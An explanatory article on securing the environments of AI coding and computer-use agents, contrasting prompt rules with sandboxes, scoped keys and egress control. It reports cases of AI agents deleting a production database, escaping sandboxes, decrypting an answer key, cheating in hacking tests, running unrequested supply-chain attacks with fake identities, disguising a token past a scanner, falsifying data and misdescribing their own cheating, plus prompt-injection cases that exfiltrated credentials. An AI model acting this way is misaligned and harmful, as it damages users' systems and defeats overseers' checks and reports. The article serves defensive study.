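# Securing the environment of an AI agent that may not behave

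## What does it mean to secure an environment against the model working in it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can run commands, change files and send requests over a network. Developers train models to follow rules and add further rules to the instructions for each task. Securing the agent's environment is a separate job, which is to limit what the agent can reach or change, using controls outside the model that work whatever the model outputs. Most of the techniques come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have had to run untrusted programs since the days when many users shared one machine.

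### One action, from text to effect

Suppose a developer starts a coding assistant in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code) and gives it a shell, a text interface for running nearly any program on a computer. A key to the company's cloud account is stored somewhere on the disk. The developer asks the assistant to find out why a test deployment keeps failing.

The model can reach all of this only through a harness, the ordinary software that passes it text, executes its tool calls and returns the results. The model "only proposes a tool call", as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) puts it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final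 message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times, until a reply contains no tool call.

Suppose the model gets a credentials error and then proposes a command that deletes a storage volume in the cloud account. The command is still only text, and four pieces of software can each refuse it before the volume is deleted. First, the harness parses the text and may compare it with a list of permitted commands. If the command passes, the operating system starts a process that tries to read the account's key from the disk, and the operating system can allow or refuse the read. The process then tries to connect to the cloud provider, and a firewall or proxy can drop the connection. Finally, the provider's server checks the key and its permissions before deleting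 the volume.

### Requested and enforced

Now suppose the developer forbids deletions in the prompt. The model computes its next output from text that includes this instruction, which makes a deletion less likely, but no software checks the output against the instruction. If the developer instead issues a key that can only read logs, the provider's server rejects any deletion, whatever led the model to propose it.

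A rule in the prompt relies on **model compliance**, the model's tendency to follow the rules given by its training, its system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's developer) and its user. The restricted key is an example of **environment security**, which limits what an agent can reach or change. These limits are enforced outside the model and apply whatever the model outputs.

The two are easy to confuse because products often contain both and describe them in nearly the same words. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated place to run code with restricted access to files, processes, networks and the host machine. Its harness also adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox and listing the folders the agent may write to, but only the sandbox enforces these limits. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, as Bolin notes, so tools that a user connects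 from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness enforces permission rules, while instructions in the prompt or the project's instruction file only shape what the model tries.

| Where the rule against deletion stands | What it acts on | If the model proposes the deletion anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt or project file | The model's next output | Nothing stops it |
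| A harness rule that matches command text | Commands in the expected wording | The harness refuses, unless the wording differs |
| A sandbox with no route to the provider | Every connection from the sandbox | The connection fails |
| A key without deletion rights | Every request that uses the key | The provider refuses |

The harness rule in the table is weaker than it looks. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command's usual form will miss the same program invoked another way. It says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends sandboxing when a restriction has to hold. A rule therefore has to be outside the model and also restrict what a command does, rather than how the command is written.

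A deletion much like the imagined one happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem and deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway with a single request. The volume held the production database and the recent backups. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* cites the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that this took nine seconds. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that the rules the agent broke were in both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules, and that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". But both were requests to the same model. Defence in depth requires several independent controls for one objective, so that one failure does not defeat it, and a prohibition written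 twice into a prompt hardly provides them.

Crane's story relies on the agent's own explanation of what it had done, which Landymore rightly treats as unreliable. The part about the environment is better supported. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the access token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's server carried out the authenticated request at once, as it would have for any deployment script. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but those who used the programming interface did not. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the interface, where it will work just as well whatever an agent's reason for deleting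 something.

### Four causes of harmful action

A model may misbehave for different reasons. It may have misaligned aims and pursue something its developer and user do not want. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that one model identified the benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key. Whether "aims" is the right word for this is debatable, but the models were not mistaken about how to get the results they pursued. A model may also make a mistake. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

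The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the agent's input so that the agent carries them out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, describes a case in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out. It sent them using a network command that the harness had wrongly exempted from human approval.

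The remaining cause is a careless or malicious user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a safety classifier had nothing anomalous to detect, since the instruction came from the user, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

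Anthropic classifies this last case as prompt injection, with the user as the carrier, though it could also be called carelessness. An environment that had to settle such questions before acting would be unreliable. At the point where software can refuse it, the action is a request to read a certain file or connect to a certain address, and it looks the same under all four causes. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whatever the cause. In OpenAI's hosted containers, according to Xu and colleagues, the model and its container receive only placeholders, and a proxy outside inserts the real secret when a request is going to an approved destination. The same proxy provides egress control, which restricts the requests that can leave an environment and the network destinations they can reach. Anthropic concluded that only egress control and limits on file access would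 have worked in the email exercise.

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and instructions affect the likelihood. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius, which grows with every permission people grant, even if the model's behaviour never changes. Much recent work on agent security therefore argues that **good behaviour lowers risk, but the limit on damage should not depend on it**. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, for example, accepts that a robust and benign model leaves less for the other defences to do, but argues that security must not rely on the model alone.

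The thesis is about where to put the limit, and it does not predict that models will misbehave. The email exercise, in which the model did what its user had typed, is enough reason for someone who thinks today's models are very well aligned to accept it. The overall strength of the case depends on how often models break rules and how a determined attacker can exploit the exceptions.

### Walls, doors and guards

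Treating the model as an *untrusted component* means building a security argument that assumes nothing about how the model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* neither assumes nor rules out that a model has hidden misaligned goals or a backdoor in its parameters. The *security boundary* separates the model from everything worth protecting. Every request from an untrusted component must cross this boundary and can be refused there. The *reference monitor* checks each request against a policy and permits or rejects it. It may consist of several parts, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, provided that together they catch every action that matters. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and a web page that the agent reads cannot widen it.

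The *trusted computing base* is the set of all components that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. For the coding assistant, it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor and the policy. It excludes the model, the files in the repository, and most tools and their outputs. If anyone relies on the harness to block commands, the part that blocks them is also in the trusted computing base. Because that part handles text from the model, it must withstand attacks in that text.

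These ideas are older than language models by half a century. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door who can tell which users may come in. They drew up eight design principles, of which four bear most directly on agents:

- **Least privilege:** a component gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.
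- **Complete mediation:** every request passes the check, by every route.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** access requires explicit permission, so that whatever nobody thought about stays closed.
- **Economy of mechanism:** the protective machinery stays small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.

The PocketOS token clearly violated least privilege. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code illustrates complete mediation. The agent can reach a file through the harness's built-in file tools or through a program it starts from the shell, and because different layers govern the two paths, a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. People complain when a list of permissions is too short and blocks their legitimate work, but when a list of prohibitions is too short, the actions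 it wrongly allows go unnoticed in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and practitioners have followed them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of the field while simplicity and complete mediation had failed to thrive. That is a concern for agents because they tend to acquire new tools and connections, and each one adds another route to check.

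Access checks also don't control what happens to information after a program has legitimately read it. The 1975 paper gives the example of a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. *Information-flow control* addresses this by labelling data according to origin or sensitivity and restricting where that data may go or what it may influence.

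### What an operating system assumes, and what a model changes

An operating system treats every program as possibly hostile. In the simplest design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the hardware checks each memory reference against the start and length of the region the program may use. Only a privileged supervisor program can change these values. Most programs are harmless, but the design doesn't rely on that. It applies the same limit to a buggy program and a malicious one, so nobody has to determine beforehand which is which.

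The same paper does not count preventing mistakes as security. Many commercial systems of the time had features that made accidental breaches unlikely, but according to the paper, it was wrong to claim that such systems provided any security at all. Rules in a prompt are roughly like those features, except that training can also make a model resist some deliberate attacks.

Much of the operating-system approach carries over to agents unchanged, because an agent still acts by opening files, starting processes and making connections. A lecture at UT Austin describes the aim as a boundary around files and connections that the operating system enforces even if the agent has misunderstood its own actions. The hard part is deciding what the limits should be. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app.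 An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can declare in advance which permissions it needs, and analysts can check that declaration against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check, because the model in effect composes a new one for each task from a request in ordinary language.

Their example is a browser agent whose user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may only open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the model's context now contains text from the page, some of which an attacker may have written, and that text could influence any software that derives the new policy from the context. Wiping the context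 and starting again is secure, but it loses what the agent has learned.

Agents are also supposed to pick up instructions as they work. They read a tool's documentation and act on it, or find that one issue depends on another and look at both. Prompt injection exploits this ability. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts that pages load from elsewhere, but a browser can usually identify the address a script came from. It is much harder to establish where an instruction in an agent's context came from.

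Letting a second model write the policy or judge the requests puts a model in the trusted computing base, although a model can at least read the user's sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with the hardware feature that stops a processor from executing data as code, which works every time. If a monitor is right in 99% of cases, an attacker can search for the other 1%, and they suspect that provable defences on such a foundation may be impossible. Even a formal policy that is enforced exactly may not capture what the user meant, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as an open research problem.

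Developers can avoid some of this by setting a coarser boundary before the task begins. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user picks a folder, and the code that the agent runs in its virtual machine can reach the files in that folder but not the rest of the disk. Software can enforce this boundary without interpreting the user's request, but the agent can access every file in the folder even when the request concerns only one.

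## How often do models break rules they have been given?

In hard tests with no attacker, recent models have broken a rule in between none and about two thirds of their runs, depending on the model, the rule and the task. Serious violations appear to be much rarer in ordinary coding work, where OpenAI counted them in fewer than one in 700 of its own models' tasks. These figures can both be right because the hard tests combine several conditions that make violations more likely.

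### Cheating in the British hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can hack. A model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment, and may attack only certain systems to get it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines how often models went beyond those limits without being prompted to. It counts an action as cheating if the action is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal that the task's designers did not intend. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

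The UK's AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, and all five attempted to cheat in some runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. That is between 37 and 67 runs per model. If the runs were independent, sampling error would be two to three percentage points either way, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It thinks the details of how each developer trains its models matter a good deal.

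These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI had another language model read each run and label the violations. It first adjusted that model to raise fewer false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. The model can still miss some violations, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts before AISI publishes a capability score, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not affected any published score.

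The violations varied widely in seriousness. Some models searched the internet for a solution, which spoils a test but harms nobody. Others probed the evaluation software for the answer, or attacked a machine that was not the target, including the one they were running on. One task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if it had not built that infrastructure securely.

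Each task had a written scope and set of rules. The headline rates combine cheating that broke a specific ban with cheating that only went outside the scope. They don't measure how often models break rules they have to infer. Later the same month, AISI ran a test whose prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools, but according to OpenAI, nobody told them explicitly what they could and could not do with it. AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause of the agents' unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of such actions across 122 attempts.

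AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did report it, they often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their chain of thought (the reasoning they write as they work) often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs the model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. A developer who wants to know how often an agent breaks its rules therefore has to examine its actions.

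### Telling a model not to cheat

In June 2025, instructions seemed to have almost no effect on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that month by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs (30.4%), and on one task o3 did it in all 21 runs. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the entire scoring function, or because the tasks are harder.

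METR then took the task on which o3 always cheated, added one of four instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR admits that the scenario was contrived and that the model could probably tell. After o3 had planned a similar shortcut on another task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered no every time, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain all of the cheating. METR knew of only one human tester who had done anything similar, even though the testers earned more for higher scores.

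*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found that o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a more situational instruction reduced the cheating to 3 out of 10 runs. The sample is tiny and a language model judged the runs. Still, the results suggest that the kind of instruction matters, and that METR's result does not cover every instruction a developer might write.

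There is better evidence for newer models that a specific prohibition works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that AISI ran on the company's flagship model before its release began in September 2026. AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

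The Astra result shows that some apparent disobedience happens because the rule was never stated. It isn't enough to conclude that models have learned to follow instructions. Astra's instruction excluded a particular place, while o3's asked for good conduct in general, and the two models had different incentives to break the rules. The models in AISI's cheating study also had written limits, and they exceeded them in about one run in ten.

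### One model, opposite results

AISI published further results from its Astra test on 28 September. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were out of scope. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The runs were simulated, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are separate safeguards that block hacking.

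The article's title describes only some of these results. AISI also ran a version with an explicit instruction that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra completed attacks only occasionally in that version. The 29.2% appears to come from the version without that instruction, in which the model had to infer from the scope that strangers' software was off limits. In a subset of runs especially likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra's reasoning mentioned scope every time, often before it went out of scope.

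Astra also often asked for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a reply gives an agent some latitude, but hardly enough to justify forging identities.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. One test uses auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks the agent's risky commands. In the test, the second model has just refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra in none. In another test, the agent runs into an obstacle such as an access-denied error, usually with little at stake. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and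 Astra in 19%.

OpenAI also built a test resembling AISI's from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking tasks. It placed a second flag in a neighbouring service that was easier to break into. No rule explicitly forbids attacking that service, but a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, though the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%. Astra never attacked the service, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

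| What counts as a violation | How the model learns of the limit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a refused command (OpenAI) | Written in the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round an access error or warning (OpenAI) | Signalled by the obstacle | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted service (OpenAI) | Implied | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completing an attack on outside software (AISI) | Implied by the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

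Greater hacking skill may explain part of the reversal, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a more skilled model will finish more of those it starts. Training could also have taught Astra to leave nearby infrastructure alone but had less effect on what it does to strangers' projects. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they turn up in training, but says it did not build training tasks to match the planted-service test. This second explanation is a guess, though OpenAI warns that a zero on the planted-service test does not establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere. Without AISI's test, the three OpenAI results in the table would have suggested that the newer model was safer.

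### The effect of a production setup

All these tests remove things that customers normally have, and restoring them can make a large difference. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its target during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it found that such attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

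OpenAI's incident report is inconsistent about which product this result concerns. The opening of its alignment chapter refers to the ChatGPT harness, but the fuller account at the end refers to Codex. Codex seems more likely, because the fuller account uses the result to support its point that the Codex system prompts encourage models to stay within bounds.

The drop is also relative, so the rate that remains depends on the baseline. OpenAI says that the tendency can fall to less than one per cent of the baseline. If the baseline were the 55.4% that Sol reached in the planted-service test, for example, that would leave roughly one run in 200.

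The main difficulty for a developer deciding what to rely on is that the system prompt and the harness changed at the same time, and OpenAI reports only their combined effect. A system prompt works only if the model complies with it, while a harness can also block commands. If the prompt caused most of the effect, the finding is good news about how models respond to clear instructions, but it is little evidence of what would happen if an agent disregarded them.

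Another OpenAI test measures the effect of instructing agents when to ask the user for confirmation. It puts them in simulated workplaces, with email, web browsing and sales software, and gives them ambiguous requests that can always be completed safely. Without this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. With it, the rate fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Customers get the confirmation policy by default, so the lower figures better reflect what they would see.

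In production, other models also check the agent's actions. OpenAI tested one such check, auto-review, on runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This protection is useful, but it doesn't change how often the agent tries to break a rule.

### Violations outside tests

The Next Web describes a July 2026 case from internal use at OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long-running work, known for tackling a famous mathematics problem, had broken out of its sandbox. The model had disguised an authentication token to get it past a scanner and had posted results to a public code repository that OpenAI had ruled off limits.

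A single incident can't show how often models break rules, but it does weaken one innocent explanation of the test results. A model may treat a hacking challenge as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, a possibility METR raised about its own tasks. Posting results to a forbidden repository is harder to explain that way, because the restriction was explicit and, according to The Next Web, the model was in use rather than under test.

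In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models. OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents, so the decision alone does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the version already on sale. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that it completed AISI's most advanced cyber test, but that test measures skill and does not show whether the model stays in scope.

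### From test rates to ordinary use

Models break rules more often when tasks are hard and when they have longer to work on them. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised before the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI attributes some of this behaviour to training, which had sometimes reinforced workarounds by rewarding them. For example, it told one agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time itself and received a reward.

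Most users do not set impossible tasks on purpose, but they do give agents expired credentials and broken tools. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had just run into a credentials problem. A rate from ExploitGym is therefore a poor estimate for a routine bug fix, but it gives some indication of what an agent may try when a routine fix fails.

Running the tests without safeguards also limits what they can predict. AISI and OpenAI switch off cyber classifiers to measure what a model can do, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the kind of attack Astra carried out. But cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking, so they probably would not have stopped an authenticated request to delete a storage volume.

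Models that recognise a test are harder to allow for. A model may behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it believes that nothing it does is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI replies that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of scope. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while believing it was in a test.

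Low rates of rule-breaking in tests may be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

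The closest thing to a rate for everyday work comes from OpenAI's simulation of how its own staff use Codex. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one while another model simulated the responses of their tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. It raised milder flags, for things like overclaiming success, on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

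These are the most relevant numbers available for a company whose agents do similar work, and they are low. But they depend on OpenAI's choice of tasks and on its monitor, which relied on the model's chain of thought. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the apparent improvement could be violations the monitor missed. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, rejects inferring how aligned a model is from counts of flags on mundane tasks. Such counts still seem reasonable for estimating how often an agent will overstep during mundane tasks, as long as nobody extends them to situations the tasks do not contain.

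Several of the serious flags were for actions that no stated rule prohibited. When a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. When another user wanted an hourly helper to deal with failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission on its chat, source-control and task-system connections and turned off approval for individual actions. Most categories of flag became less frequent with the newer model, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

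## Why is a model that almost always obeys not enough?

In OpenAI's simulation of how its own staff use Codex, a monitor raised a serious flag on about one GPT-6 Astra turn in 1,600. Even a model that well behaved usually needs elaborate limits around it, because a low rate of violations doesn't show how much damage each one does, and the rate holds only under conditions like those in which it was measured. Six premises support this conclusion. Each faces a serious objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

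### Tendency and ability

Training and prompts influence what a model tends to do but don't limit what it can do. Anthropic says this of all its model-level defences, in which it includes system prompts, training changes and classifiers.

Anthropic's own capability tests illustrate the difference between what a model is able to do and what it is willing to do. Some of these tests use "helpful-only" variants of its models, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes a test in which Anthropic told such a variant to run a voter-suppression campaign on simulated social media. The variant met 73.3% of the 70 success criteria on average, although Anthropic judged that many steps of a real operation would still need substantial human direction. The fully trained versions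 refused essentially from the first turn. They presumably have much the same skills, and the extra training mainly changed their willingness to use them.

A model that would delete a production database only once in a trillion tasks is as good as one that can't, but it is hard to know when a model is that reliable. An engineer can read the permissions on a key and see that they block every deletion, whereas a model's rate of deletions has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate covers only inputs like the sampled ones. Removing the randomness from a model's output doesn't solve this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a model that always responds identically to the same input can still produce a prohibited action when an attacker changes the input.

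### Small rates and large numbers

Suppose an agent commits a serious violation in one task in 10,000, and a company gives it 2,000 tasks every working day. The company should expect one violation a week and 50 in a year of 250 working days. If the violations are independent, the chance of getting through the first week without one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

The 37% figure, unlike the expected number, holds only if violations are independent. Real violations cluster in difficult or broken tasks, so one company might see none for months while another sees several in a day.

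The fifty violations might also all be minor. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some idea of how severity varies. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's requests for approval with a classifier, a model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and graded the harm in them from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Most flagged sessions were therefore less serious.

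As the objection says, not every violation becomes a disaster. Whether one does depends largely on what the agent could reach at the time. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in a disposable container, somebody only has to restart it. Companies limit what careful employees can do alone for the same reason.

Companies also tend to give a model wider access as its behaviour improves. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. If the violation rate falls tenfold while a company runs ten times as many tasks with broader permissions, the number of violations stays the same and the worst of them can do more damage.

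### Attackers choose the input

An attacker looks for the input on which the model does worst, and often gets more than one try. Anthropic reports that on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, which is odd if the attackers were adapting, because attackers who learn from their failures should succeed more often than those who don't.

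Rounding may account for some of the gap. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean 0.05%, in which case 100 independent attempts would give 4.9%. The gap could also arise because the average hides weak spots. If the model were immune in 18 of the benchmark's 19 scenarios and gave in 1.9% of the time in the other, the average single-attempt rate would be 0.1%, as reported. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the model would have an 85% chance of having given in at least once in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, so the average over all 19 would be only about 4.5%.

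These numbers are invented, and Opus 4.7's failures may have been less concentrated. But in a similar test of a later model, Claude Opus 5, all the failures were in one scenario. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for that model, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800.

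The benchmark's attacks were also less "adaptive" than the word suggests, because most of the adapting happened before the test and against other models. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that expert testers had refined against earlier models, choosing ones that had worked on several of those models. Attacks from a fixed pool tend to resemble one another, so when one fails, others like it probably will too.

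The same system card includes results from an attacker that did improve with practice. Gray Swan's tool Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. When it found no successful attacks on the latest models in coding tasks, Gray Swan trained a stronger version on older Claude models. The table compares the stronger version's results against Opus 4.7 with extended thinking on to what would be expected if attempts were independent.

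| Test of Claude Opus 4.7 | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks, tool use | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Shade, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99.1% | 60.0% |
| Shade, coding, with added safeguards | 0.43% | 200 | 57.8% | 25% |
| Shade, computer use | 0.46% | 200 | 60.2% | 7.1% |

Every measured figure is lower than independence would predict, as one would expect if some scenarios are much weaker than others. So 6% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a determined attacker will hijack a particular agent. That chance may be close to zero, or close to 100% if the agent's work resembles a weak scenario, and attackers have good reason to look for such agents.

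These tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the deployment and are more likely to be caught the more often they try. This is a good reason not to assume the 60% applies to a working product. But an attacker who hides text in a public web page gets an attempt at every agent that reads it, without attacking any of them twice. If 100,000 agents read the page while doing tasks like those in the benchmark, a 0.1% success rate would mean 100 hijacked agents on average.

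Persistent attackers also succeed more often against other developers' models. In an independent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, cited by the technology news site VentureBeat, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could continue over several turns. Customers often cannot look up how much persistence helps an attacker against the model they use. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how injection success grew with repeated attempts.

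### When obedience does the damage

In Anthropic's February email exercise, Claude sent out a deceived employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Perfect obedience would not have prevented these leaks, because a model that always obeyed would have sent the credentials in all 25 runs.

The researcher's prompt remained a hazard. Staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

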